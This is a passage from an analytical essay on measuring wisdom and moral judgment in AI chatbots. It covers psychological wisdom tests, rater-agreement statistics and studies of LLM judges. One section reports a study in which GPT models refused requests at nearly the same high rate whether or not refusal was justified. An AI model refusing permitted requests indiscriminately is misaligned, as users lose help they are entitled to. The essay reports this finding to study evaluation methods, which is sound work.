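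Other studies find that irrelevant changes still affect models' moral judgments. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, report that models' choices were highly sensitive to changes such as relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral preferences were invalid. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) used short stories that had a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant mood but no moral bearing on the dilemma. According to Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, such material shifted models' judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity.

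These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. The 1,000-case test measures whether a model names the same features, and the other two measure whether it reaches the same judgment. A chatbot could mention the father's wish and the danger of a fall every time, and still favour the care home more often after reading a sad story about a lost dog. For a claim about good judgment, stability in the judgment matters more than stability in the features named.

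Zhu and Lazar's own results show the same gap between naming considerations and using them. They reanalysed MoReBench, a test in which philosophers wrote rubrics for moral dilemmas and an LLM judge marked models' analyses against those rubrics. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.9% on a sample of 100 cases, and the much smaller LLaMA 3.1 8B scored 53.5%. Zhu and Lazar then asked the models to write rubrics, as the philosophers had. Claude's covered 89.0% of what the human rubrics contained, and LLaMA's covered 86.2%.

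Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that models know far more about moral considerations than their ordinary answers show. That seems right, but a measure on which a small, old model scores nearly as well as a leading one is a poor guide to differences in judgment. Either the two models hardly differ in the quality being measured, or the score hardly depends on it. Zhu and Lazar themselves distinguish knowing the considerations from organising them into a reasonable answer.

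They also found that 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's own requirement that criteria be general. When they rewrote these rubrics and marked the same answers again, scores rose by 18.4 points on average. Since the answers had not changed, this is direct evidence, on the causal view, that something other than moral reasoning produced a large part of the scores.

Fewer researchers have tested whether advice changes when it should. Lazar describes a study, conducted with Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali, in which users asked for help getting around a rule. Some rules were unjust or absurd, while in other cases refusal was clearly justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in all conditions. xAI's Grok distinguished between the cases almost as little, but tended to help. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better. The GPT models would have scored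 very well on a test containing only cases where refusal was justified, although the reasons for refusing apparently had little effect on them.

In a further experiment, Lazar and two colleagues wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each giving more reason to choose it than the one below. A ladder might describe larger and larger gifts to a hospital. Models put the statements in the expected order about 97% of the time. The researchers then had the models choose repeatedly between each statement and 30 unrelated ones. A coherent model should choose a statement more often the higher it is on its ladder. The best models scored only 70 to 80% on this test, and one model without the usual later training scored 10%. A model that recognises a reason as stronger therefore may not give it more weight when choosing. Lazar does not expect these forced choices to match what models would do in practice.

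### Evidence from inside the model

Experiments on prompts can show that a detail affects the advice, but not how it does so. The father's wishes might affect the advice because the model represents them as his and gives them weight, or because the phrase "wants to stay" makes certain sentences more likely. Testing many different wordings can help distinguish these explanations. It is more direct to look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies the consideration, then strengthen or suppress that pattern.

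To show that such a pattern represents respect for the father's wishes, a researcher would need three results. The pattern should appear whenever someone's wishes are at stake, however the situation is worded. Suppressing it should make the advice less responsive to those wishes. Suppressing an unrelated pattern of the same strength should not have that effect. This last condition is easy to neglect, and Anthropic's experiment on Claude Opus 4.8's awareness of tests did not meet it.

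Researchers have begun to apply related methods to traits that involve values. *Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team says safety features make Gemini less 'spiritual'* (Greene, 2026) reports on four experiments with three small models from Meta and Google. Developers had trained the models not to claim consciousness. The researchers concluded that this training also made the models less willing than people are to attribute minds to other things. They also concluded that inducing the models to assert their own consciousness brought the models' stated beliefs and values closer to those of humans. The article uses the term "consciousness vector" for a direction in a model's internal activity.

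An intervention of this kind can show that something inside a model affects its answers about values, but not what that something is. A change that makes a model claim consciousness might alter a belief about minds or merely relax a learned reluctance to discuss them, and both could shift the answers in the same way. Identifying the cause would be harder for balance, because a researcher has to find examples of balanced advice before she can look for the pattern behind them. If she chooses the examples with a rubric that rewards length, she may find a pattern for length. Internal evidence can therefore support a good behavioural test but can't replace one.

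### The objection that there may be no single attribute

Suppose a chatbot passes every experiment. Its advice changes with the father's wishes, the cause of his falls and the daughter's money, but not with the car. It might do this through hundreds of separate habits learned from different kinds of text, with nothing inside it that corresponds to wisdom. Borsboom and colleagues' first condition would then fail, and a wisdom score would be invalid even though the advice was excellent. An evaluator who only wants good advice for the daughter may reasonably ask why that matters.

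Defenders can reply by keeping the causal requirement but applying it to a narrower attribute, such as "sensitivity to the father's wishes", which the experiments give good reason to think the chatbot has. Freiesleben objects that once defenders define an attribute as behaviour, it can no longer cause that behaviour. But a glass is fragile before anyone drops it, and the structure that makes it fragile also explains why it breaks. Whatever makes a chatbot responsive to people's wishes can likewise explain its test scores without being identical to them.

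This reply defends narrow scores but leaves the broad one in doubt. In Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash was worse than people at identifying and weighing relevant features but better at recognising missing information. This split would be surprising if one attribute produced all three abilities, although the experiment was not designed to test how they are related. The broad score might instead summarise several abilities that together make up wisdom but are not caused by it.

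Defenders can also draw on *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, where Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that an unobserved attribute can cause differences between individuals without operating as a process within any one of them. For example, the amount of training on careful advice might explain why some models do better than others on balance, foresight and uncertainty alike, even if each model handles the three in different ways. A developer comparing its model with a competitor's needs only a cause of this kind. But to claim that wisdom led its model to give the daughter a particular answer, the developer needs evidence about what happens within that model.

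A training experiment could test whether the abilities share a cause. A developer could train one copy of a model to weigh people's wishes in disputes about money, and another copy on equally long and polished answers that ignore those wishes. The developer would then change the relevant details in the care-home case and compare the two copies. If the first copy was also more sensitive to the father's falls and better at noticing missing facts, that would be evidence for a common attribute. If it was better only at weighing wishes, the developer would have reason to report that ability under its own name.

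## The view that wisdom is not one measurable quality

Sceptics doubt that a wisdom score measures a single attribute, because they think the word "wisdom" covers several qualities that need not occur together. An adviser who knows a lot about old age may be poor at noticing what the person seeking advice has left out, and a single score would hide that difference. Sceptics also point out that psychologists define wisdom in different ways, that different tests identify different people as wise, and that reasonable people can give the same reply different marks.

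### Theories of wisdom

Psychologists published the first formal definition and test of wisdom in 1990. Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2023) observe in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* that there have since been almost as many definitions as research teams.

The 1990 definition came from Paul Baltes's group at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, which treated wisdom as expertise in how to live. In their test, the Berlin wisdom paradigm, a person thinks aloud about a problem such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. Trained raters then mark the answer on five criteria:

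- factual knowledge about human nature and the course of life
- procedural knowledge, meaning strategies for handling life's problems
- attention to the person's age, circumstances and culture
- tolerance of values that differ from one's own
- recognition that much is uncertain, and ways of dealing with it

In Robert Sternberg's balance theory, wisdom depends less on what people know than on whether they use it for the common good. This involves balancing their own interests against those of others and of society, in both the short and the long term.

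Igor Grossmann and his colleagues define wisdom as a way of reasoning about conflicts. They ask people to read about a dispute, for example in a letter to an advice column, then predict how it will unfold and explain why. Raters check the answers for six things: taking the perspective of the people involved, expecting change, considering several possible outcomes, admitting the limits of one's knowledge, seeking compromise and seeking a resolution.

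These theories could rank two replies to the daughter differently. Suppose the first reply explains how health tends to change after a fall, how families differ and what nobody can predict, then advises her to accept her father's refusal. The second says little about ageing but proposes a two-week trial stay in the care home. A Berlin rater would probably prefer the first. A rater using Grossmann's criteria would give the second credit for compromise, which is not among the Berlin criteria. A rater following Sternberg would ask whether either plan was fair to both the daughter and her father.

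*Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 opinion article by psychologists and computer scientists (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues), offers an account of wisdom meant for AI as well as people. It describes wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't solve, because the values at stake have no common scale or because nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Some of these strategies produce possible answers, and in the care-home case they might be rules of thumb such as "respect people's wishes" and "avoid the worst outcome", which lead to opposite answers.

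A second set of strategies, which Johnson and colleagues call metacognitive, manages the first. These strategies include finding missing information (why did the father fall?), choosing between conflicting rules, and checking that the result makes sense. They involve skills such as intellectual humility, deferring to people who know more, imagining different ways events could go, adapting to context, seeking other perspectives and balancing viewpoints.

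Johnson and colleagues believe that the differences between theories of wisdom hide a shared core of skills. Their view has some support from a common model that a group of wisdom researchers agreed on in 2019. In this model, a wise person considers and balances several perspectives, reflects, adapts to the situation and is intellectually humble. The model also requires moral aims, such as weighing other people's interests against one's own.

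The moral part of wisdom is harder to settle. Johnson and colleagues accept that metacognition is not the whole of wisdom, since most theories also make concern for others central. The entry on wisdom in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still lists as an open problem whether empathy is part of wisdom or separate from it. A chatbot could understand every member of the family perfectly and use this to help the brother pressure his father into signing over the house. It would have most of the skills on Johnson and colleagues' list, but an evaluator could not tell from the shared core alone whether it should get a high mark for wisdom.

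### How Johnson and colleagues would measure machine wisdom

Johnson and colleagues say that test prompts must contain enough detail to resemble a real situation, because wisdom depends on context. They also say that raters must judge how the model reached its answer as well as the answer itself.

One article suggests starting with the tasks that psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. Evaluators would write new, more detailed versions of these tasks, and raters would score the models' reflections against criteria fixed in advance. The raters could be people, or other models if their scores converge. The tests should include decisions that AI agents may face themselves, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. The article adds that no test can replace real-world experience, so developers should introduce such systems slowly.

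This is a sensible plan for building a test, but it leaves much of the validation undone. Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability, and a rubric based on Grossmann's criteria would measure wisdom as Grossmann defines it. Judging the process, as the plan requires, is also difficult. Johnson and colleagues cite research suggesting that models' explanations often do not match the reasoning that produced their answers, and they warn that an answer may please a human rater for the wrong reasons. A rater who reads only a humble explanation can't tell whether the model's reasoning was humble too.

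They mention one narrower kind of test with well-developed methods, which checks whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence in each, about 80 should be right. The method needs answers that somebody can check, so it can't be applied directly to whether the father should move.

### Tests that disagree about who is wise

If different tests all measured wisdom, the same people should do well on them. Glück, König and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure wisdom*, gave four established tests to 170 people in the Austrian province of Carinthia. Acquaintances responding to newspaper and radio appeals had nominated 47 of them as particularly wise, and the other 123 were a comparison group.

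Three of the tests were self-report questionnaires. The Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale covers difficult experiences, handling emotions, reflection on the past, openness and humour. The Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale covers the desire to understand things deeply, the habit of seeing them from several sides, and compassion. The Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory covers inner peace and a sense of unity with others and with nature. The fourth test was a Berlin task about people who realise they have not achieved what they wanted in life. To save money, the researchers scored it for only 94 people.

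| Correlation | Self-Assessed | Three-Dimensional | Self-Transcendence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-Dimensional | 0.26 | | |
| Self-Transcendence | 0.50 | 0.58 | |
| Berlin task | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

A correlation of 0.26 is low for two tests of the same quality. Under the usual statistical assumptions, someone in the top half on one test would have a 58% chance of being in the top half on the other, compared with 50% by chance. Random error explains little of the low correlation, because the questionnaires had reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.86, and correcting for these raises the correlation only to 0.30.

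Glück and colleagues also used factor analysis, a method that finds groups of scores that rise and fall together. They found three groups, which largely matched three of the tests, while the self-transcendence questionnaire was spread across all three groups. The groups correlated with each other at only 0.11 to 0.17. The Three-Dimensional scale correlated more strongly with self-reported openness to experience (0.59) and self-reported ability to handle one's own emotions (0.63) than with any other wisdom test.

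The study may somewhat overstate how much the tests disagree. Only about a tenth of those invited to join the comparison group accepted, and the researchers suspect that those who did were unusually interested in life's difficulties. If the participants differed less in wisdom than people in general do, the correlations between tests would be too low. The figures for the Berlin task are also imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.41 around the correlation of 0.23.

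Other studies also find weak correlations between wisdom tests. Dong and colleagues give 0.20 to 0.40 as the usual range. Glück and Weststrate, in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (2022), put the usual ceiling at about 0.30. They note that correlations can be low even between tests that use the same method. The Berlin test and a related one from Bremen, which asks people to think aloud about themselves instead of a fictional person, correlated at only 0.27. They also raise the possibility that wisdom does not exist as a single overarching quality.

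Some evidence also counts against the sceptical view. In Glück and colleagues' study, the four tests all correlated positively with one another, and people nominated as wise scored higher than the comparison group on every test. This would be unlikely if the tests had nothing to do with wisdom. But nomination accounted for only 6% to 14% of the variation in scores, some nominators barely knew the person they nominated, and the difference on the Berlin task was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for education and vocabulary. The tests seem to have something in common, but not enough for a score on one to replace a score on another.

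### Describing oneself as wise and giving a wise answer

Dong and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to what the two methods measure. A questionnaire records how wise people feel their own thoughts and actions are, usually in everyday life, while a performance test such as the Berlin task records how wise an answer seems to other people. Because the test's problems are deliberately hard and people are encouraged to do their best, it probably measures the most wisdom a person can manage, which may be well above their usual level.

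The two methods also give different impressions of how wise people are. *Looking Beyond Linear*, a study of wisdom and well-being, used two tests of each kind on the same group. It scored both the Berlin test and the Three-Dimensional questionnaire from 1 to 7, and the averages were 2.33 and 4.85 respectively. The scales have different meanings, so this does not prove that people overrate themselves, but there are other reasons to suspect it. Wise people should know their own faults and may answer modestly, while a foolish person may claim to be wise.

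Dong and colleagues' meta-analysis, which combined results from many earlier studies, found that both kinds of test were related to openness and to well-being, especially personal growth. According to their plain-language summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people who report being wise also report more positive emotions, satisfaction, independence and better relationships, whereas people who give wise answers to dilemmas tend to be oriented towards growth and to find purpose in life. A researcher who asks whether wisdom makes people happy may therefore get a different answer depending on the test.

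Some researchers have tried to make self-reports more accurate by tying them to one event. People taking the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, introduced by Brienza and colleagues in 2018, recall a real conflict with a close friend, describe when it happened and what they thought and felt, and then answer 21 questions about how they reasoned at the time. Dong and colleagues report that this measure is less prone to flattering answers than general questionnaires, and that people's wisdom varied substantially from one situation to another. A single event is therefore a poor guide to how wise someone is in general, though scores on the Berlin and Grossmann tests show some consistency across problems.

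An evaluator who marks a chatbot's reply to the daughter is giving it a performance test. The prompt is clearly about a hard family decision, so the model has every cue to be thoughtful. The mark is weak evidence of what the model does when the same consideration is buried in a request to compare bus routes to the care home. Asking the model whether it usually considers other people's wishes would be equivalent to a questionnaire, and Contreras found that models' descriptions of themselves can differ from their behavior.

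People who do well on one wisdom test often do not do well on another, but this finding does not transfer directly to AI. Language models' scores on several wisdom tests might correlate strongly merely because the models differ in size. The human results give developers a reason to try more than one test, but a sceptic would need data on models to claim that model scores also differ from test to test.

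### When more than one mark is defensible

Sceptics also point to disagreement over a single reply. Suppose a chatbot recommends a trial stay and gives the father's wish to stay at home one sentence. A geriatric nurse might call this balanced because two falls make safety urgent. She might also accept that a colleague could call it unbalanced, because an 84-year-old's wish to stay in his own house deserves more than a sentence. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where more than one rating of the same answer is defensible.

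Evaluators usually check an LLM judge by collecting several human ratings of each answer, combining them into one correct label, often by majority vote, and counting how often the judge matches it. Most also require each person to choose exactly one rating, which discards information. For example, two panels of ten nurses might each rate the same reply, with six nurses in each panel choosing "balanced" and four choosing "unbalanced". In one panel, all ten think either rating is reasonable and pick the one they slightly prefer. In the other, six are sure the reply is balanced and four are sure it is not. Both panels produce identical records and the same label, "balanced".

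If each nurse could instead tick every mark she considers acceptable, the evaluator would see whether the nurses all accept both marks or disagree about what balance requires. If they all accept both, the evaluator has no reason to fault an LLM judge for choosing either. If they disagree, the evaluator needs to hear their arguments before deciding what the rubric should say.

The change can also affect which LLM judge looks best. Of ten replies to the daughter, for example, the nurses agree that three are balanced and three are unbalanced. They think either mark is acceptable for the other four, but when forced to choose, most say "balanced". One LLM judge calls all four balanced but gets one of the six clear replies wrong, calling a reply that ignores the father balanced. A second LLM judge gets all six clear replies right and calls the other four unbalanced.

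| | Matches the forced choice | Gives an acceptable mark |
|---|---|---|
| First LLM judge | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Second LLM judge | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

If forced to choose, the evaluator would pick the first LLM judge, even though it is the only one that gave a mark no nurse would defend. The second judge lost four points because it resolved open cases differently from the majority.

Guerdan and colleagues compared the two ways of validating LLM judges on real data from 11 rating tasks, using nine commercial language models. Judges chosen by forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using all the acceptable ratings. That was the largest gap they found, so the loss may be smaller on other rubrics.

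Collecting all acceptable marks lets generous raters make every LLM judge look good, and if they accept every mark, no judge can fail. An evaluator can limit this by asking raters for a short reason for each mark they accept. She also has to report the score as a range. In the example, at least three and at most seven of the ten replies are balanced, so the range is 30% to 70%. The two LLM judges would have reported 80% and 30%.

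Evaluators can remove some of the indeterminacy. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a related workshop paper, distinguishes ambiguous instructions from vague concepts. An instruction is ambiguous if it lacks the context needed to work out what the speaker wants. The daughter's message is ambiguous if she might want either a recommendation or help in thinking the decision through, and one more sentence from her would fix that. A concept is vague if it is poorly defined, as "balance" is until the rubric specifies whether it means equal space or deserved weight. After both problems are fixed, two nurses who understand the rubric in the same way may still differ over how much weight an old man's wish deserves.

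Raters sometimes disagree for reasons other than indeterminacy in the quality they are rating. In *Thin-Slice Measurement of Wisdom*, raters marked the same answers on the Berlin criteria and on a set of Chinese criteria. Student raters agreed acceptably on every criterion except the Chinese criterion "spirituality of disengagement", which the researchers thought the students had found hard to understand. Two middle-aged raters then marked that criterion with high consistency (0.83). A sceptic who saw only the students' marks might have concluded that the quality could not be measured.

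Indeterminacy alone is also weak evidence that wisdom is not one quality. People can disagree about whether a man of 1.80 metres is tall, although height is a single measurable quantity. The sceptic's argument is stronger when raters disagree because they give different weight to considerations such as the father's safety and his freedom, since a finer scale would not resolve that disagreement.

### Whether wisdom produces its components or consists of them

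The sceptic's doubts affect how to interpret internal consistency, a statistic that test designers often report. It measures how strongly the parts of a test are related to each other, and whether it counts as evidence depends on how the parts relate to the whole.

In a reflective measure, one underlying quality produces all the components. Several thermometers in the same bath all read high because the water is hot. If wisdom works like this, a wiser chatbot should tend to do better at balance, foresight and admitting uncertainty. In a formative measure, the components together make up the quality. A family's standard of living, for example, might consist of its income, housing and health. A pay rise improves the family's standard of living even if its housing and health stay the same, so the three components wouldn't be expected always to rise together.

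The usual measure of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. If the components vary by about the same amount, it depends only on how many there are (k) and on their average correlation (r):

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For three components with an average correlation of 0.6, alpha is 1.8 / 2.2, or 0.82, which most researchers would call good. With an average correlation of 0.1, it is 0.3 / 1.2, or 0.25, which most would call useless. The low figure is a serious fault in a reflective measure, because the components do not seem to have a common cause, but it is not a fault in a formative measure. Balance and foresight may be unrelated and still both belong in the total.

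A high alpha isn't evidence that a formative measure is valid either. An LLM judge that lets one general impression decide all three marks would raise alpha from 0.25 to 0.82 without any change in the replies. Trying to raise alpha can also make the measure worse. Suppose balance and admission of uncertainty correlate at 0.5, and foresight correlates with each of them at 0.1. Alpha is then 0.48. Dropping foresight raises it to 0.67, but the score no longer covers whether the chatbot considers what happens when the father's money runs out.

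Even for a reflective measure, a high alpha is only limited evidence that wisdom is one quality. All four tests in Glück and colleagues' study had an alpha between 0.83 and 0.90 for the total score, yet most of them were only weakly related to each other. A long questionnaire can also have a high alpha when its items are weakly correlated. The self-transcendence questionnaire had 25 items and an alpha of 0.83, which by the formula above implies an average correlation between items of only about 0.16.

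Glück and colleagues' data partly support each interpretation. The tests correlated weakly with each other, as one would expect if wisdom consisted of loosely related parts. But the five criteria within the Berlin task correlated at 0.39 to 0.76, even though a different pair of raters marked each one, so a single rater's general impression can't explain these correlations. Something in the answers raised all five marks, and it may have been wisdom, fluency or length.

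To defend a formative score, an evaluator has to show that its components cover what people mean by wisdom, that each is measured well, and that their weights in the total are reasonable. Whether the weights are reasonable is as much a question of values as of statistics.

### Profiles, stated values and narrower claims

A developer who accepts much of the sceptic's case can still measure something useful by reporting the components of wisdom separately, as Piran's nine-part profile of artificial wisdom does. A reader can then see, for example, that a chatbot is good at admitting uncertainty but poor at foresight, which an average would hide. A profile needs more validation than a total score, though, because the developer is making a claim about each component.

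Developers can also publish scores under several sets of values and let readers choose. Suppose an evaluator scores three models from 1 to 5 on how well their replies serve the father's wishes, his safety and the daughter's limits. Model A gets 5, 3 and 4, model B gets 3, 5 and 4, and model C gets 3, 3 and 2. The table shows each model's weighted average when the three criteria count equally, when the father's wishes count for half, and when his safety counts for half. In the last two cases, the other two criteria count for a quarter each.

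| | Equal weights | Wishes count for half | Safety counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.00 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Model B | 4.00 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Model C | 2.67 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

Model C comes last in every column, so the developers of A and B can both say that their models do better than C without taking sides on how much freedom an old man should have. A claim that A is better than B depends on that question. The method works only if the evaluator chooses the sets of values before she sees the scores, since a developer could otherwise search for weights that put its own model first. The method also relies on the underlying marks, which reasonable raters may disagree about.

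The remaining option is to narrow the construct and measure, for example, whether a model asks for missing facts before it gives advice, or whether its recommendation changes when the father's wishes do. These qualities are easier to define, raters are less likely to disagree about them, and evaluators can test them by changing one detail at a time. Glück and Weststrate would resist giving up the broader idea, because they see strong similarities between psychologists' theories of wisdom and have combined several into one model of wise behaviour. That model may eventually lead to a better test. Until then, a developer that has measured only whether its chatbot asks why the father fell can justify advertising that it asks useful questions, but not that it is wise.

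## Whether raters agree because they see the quality or because they share an error

In the invented care-home table, two raters agreed closely on the balance of five replies because both gave higher marks to longer ones. The more often real raters share a mistake like this, the weaker their agreement is as evidence. Most recent research on such shared mistakes concerns LLM judges, whose marks researchers can collect by the thousand.

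### How base rates change kappa

In an earlier example, two raters judged whether each of 100 replies was wise. They agreed on 85 of them, with a kappa of 0.70, and each rater called about half of the replies wise. Suppose the same raters now judge replies from a stronger chatbot and call nearly all of them wise.

| | Rater B: wise | Rater B: unwise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: wise | 83 | 8 | 91 |
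| Rater A: unwise | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two raters still agree on 85 of the 100 replies. But raters who passed 91% and 90% of replies at random would agree on 82.8% of them (0.91 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.10), so kappa is only 0.13 ((0.85 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828)).

Statisticians have known since 1990 that kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is much more common than the other, so some researchers leave it out. For such samples, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) instead reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. With two labels, PABAK sets chance agreement at 50% regardless of how often raters use each label, so it gives 0.70 for both chatbots. AC1 gives 0.82 for the stronger chatbot.

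Those figures are too reassuring if the purpose is to find bad advice. Of the 17 replies that at least one rater called unwise, the raters agreed on only 2. The low kappa reflects this disagreement, but kappa is also unstable with so few unwise replies. If the raters had agreed on one more, it would have risen to 0.22. An evaluator can get a clearer answer by adding bad replies to the sample and reporting agreement on good and bad replies separately.

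Skewed labels are common in practice, and they explain why Anthropic's even-handedness test had 92% agreement but a kappa of 0.55. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a medical study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa because nearly all the labels in a safety test can be "no".

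Raw agreement can exceed kappa for reasons other than chance agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, where people have compared pairs of chatbot answers. A judge that agreed with people about 85% of the time had a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since 85% agreement on three equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.78. Ties may explain some of the rest, because the 85% leaves out pairs that people called a tie and the kappa apparently includes them.

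### How a shared cue produces agreement

Correcting for chance removes agreement that raters would reach without reading the replies. It can't remove agreement that they reach by reading the replies and responding to the wrong thing. A simple model shows how large this problem can be. Suppose each rater's mark for a reply is

mark = aW + bS + e

where W is how wise the reply is, S is a style cue that every rater responds to, such as polish, and e is the rater's own error. Wisdom and style are uncorrelated, and each rater's error is unrelated to everything else. The marks, W and S all have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The share of the variation in marks that comes from wisdom is then a², the share from style is b², and the rest is individual error.

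Two raters' marks have only two parts in common, aW, which comes from wisdom, and bS, which comes from the error they share, so the marks correlate with each other at a² + b². Each rater's marks correlate with wisdom at a. If a² is 0.2 and b² is 0.6, the two raters' marks correlate at 0.80, which most evaluators would welcome, but each rater's marks correlate with wisdom at only √0.2, or about 0.45.

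Adding raters helps very little. The average mark of n raters correlates with wisdom at

a / √(a² + b² + (1 − a² − b²) / n)

With three raters the correlation is 0.48. With an unlimited number, the individual errors cancel and it rises to √0.2 / √0.8, or 0.50. The style cue never cancels, because it shifts every rater's score in the same direction.

The table shows four mixtures of wisdom and style that give the same agreement.

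| Share from wisdom | Share from style | Agreement between raters | One rater with wisdom | Unlimited raters with wisdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator who knows only how much her raters agree can't tell which row of the table describes them. She can still work out the highest possible value of a, because a² can't exceed the agreement. If raters correlate at 0.80, no single rater's marks can correlate with wisdom at more than 0.89, and if they correlate at 0.30, the maximum is 0.55. Low agreement is therefore good evidence against relying on one rater, but high agreement is compatible with marks that track wisdom closely, weakly or not at all.

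In real replies, wisdom and style may well go together, since a careful adviser may also write carefully. Marks would then correlate more strongly with wisdom than the table shows. But that extra correlation would disappear if a developer trained a model to write more gracefully without improving its advice.

### Judges that agree with one another more than with people

Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, compared LLM judges with people on a task that requires interpretation. Raters judged why a pupil had gone wrong at each of 100 moments in online mathematics lessons. The pupil might have been unsure, chosen the wrong operation, slipped while using the right method, or misunderstood the underlying idea, which the researchers call a conceptual gap. Raters could also answer that the transcript contained too little information.

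Three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed with one another at kappas of 0.755 to 0.781. Two researchers who knew the categories well initially agreed at a kappa of only 0.588. They then discussed the 29 cases on which they differed and settled each one without seeing the models' answers. The models matched the settled answers at kappas of 0.524 to 0.597, and a majority vote of the three fell within that range, at 0.568.

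The models made similar mistakes. When they missed the right category, they most often chose a conceptual gap instead. The settled answers classed six cases as slips, but 11 of the models' 18 verdicts on those cases were conceptual gaps. People found too little information in 21 cases, while each model did so in only 9 or 10. In one transcript, the pupil correctly stated two steps of a division before the recording became unclear, but all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap.

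Agreement of about 0.77 among the models overstated how well they matched people. But the models matched the settled answers about as well as the two researchers had first matched each other, so this doesn't show that the models are much worse than people. The sample is small, and the researchers deliberately chose many hard cases. The models also had the same instructions and 17 worked examples, which may have produced some of the shared error.

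Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, looked for errors shared by two kinds of judge. Ordinary LLM judges reason in words before giving a verdict. A decision model returns only a probability for each permitted answer, so it might make different errors. They gave two decision models and three LLM judges 5,003 rubric questions from seven public benchmarks, covering material including learners' essays, chatbot conversations and medical replies.

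On the 84 questions where one decision model, Jev, was most confident in a wrong answer, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors had been independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. On all seven sets that used graded levels, the LLM judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels.

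An "error" here is a disagreement with the human label, and some of the labels are doubtful. On questions with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on ones where those raters had disagreed. The judges also worked from rewritten rubrics, while the human raters had the original instructions, so the judges may have made the same errors because they all lacked the same guidance. An evaluator could test this by giving human raters only the text that the judges received.

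### Severity

Raters whose marks correlate perfectly can still differ in severity. If one nurse marks every reply two points lower for balance than her colleague does, a chatbot that needs an average of 3 to pass may fail on her marks and pass on her colleague's.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how severely 12 LLM judges from four companies marked 977 Brazilian school essays. Each judge marked every essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges' marks correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so an evaluator who looked only at correlation might treat the judges as interchangeable. But Meta's Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human scores, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them, a difference of 219 points.

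In a second collection of 1,400 American essays, the two trained human raters of each set differed in average severity by no more than 1% of the scale, while the harshest and most lenient of the 11 LLM judges differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing these extremes with a gap between only two people exaggerates the contrast, but by a fairer measure of spread the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters.

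Severity matters most when a score has to reach a threshold. If Brazilian essays needed 600 points to pass, 56% of all the essays would pass by the human scores but fail with Amazon's Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheaper judges. Adjusting the judge's average to match the human average on 100 essays cut these failures to 10%, but 16% of essays then passed despite failing by the human scores. Adjusting the average doesn't correct the judge's disagreements with people about particular essays.

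Comparing two chatbots is safer, since a judge that marks both one point too low leaves the difference between them unchanged, but only if the judge stays the same. Sunkavalli compared older and newer versions of five models and found that severity changed in all five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. On a five-point balance scale, a shift as large as Sonnet's would be about half a point. A developer that changed its LLM judge between releases could report an improvement in balance that came entirely from the new judge.

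When severity shifted, agreement with people also changed in four of the five cases. Sunkavalli had predicted that agreement would stay the same, making the shift hard to notice. Having both versions mark the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect a shift, but the smallest shift, of 19 points, needed about 100 essays.

Asking the same judge repeatedly makes its marks steadier but not more accurate. Most of the judges marked consistently enough after one reading, and the rest needed two. Yet on three of the four sets of American essays, even the best judge's marks were further from a trained rater's than a second trained rater's were. Norman and colleagues found an extreme case of consistent error in two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both gave nearly the same verdicts every time they repeated a test, but both also favoured answers because of their position, a bias that would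 make a judge perfectly consistent if it always chose the first answer.

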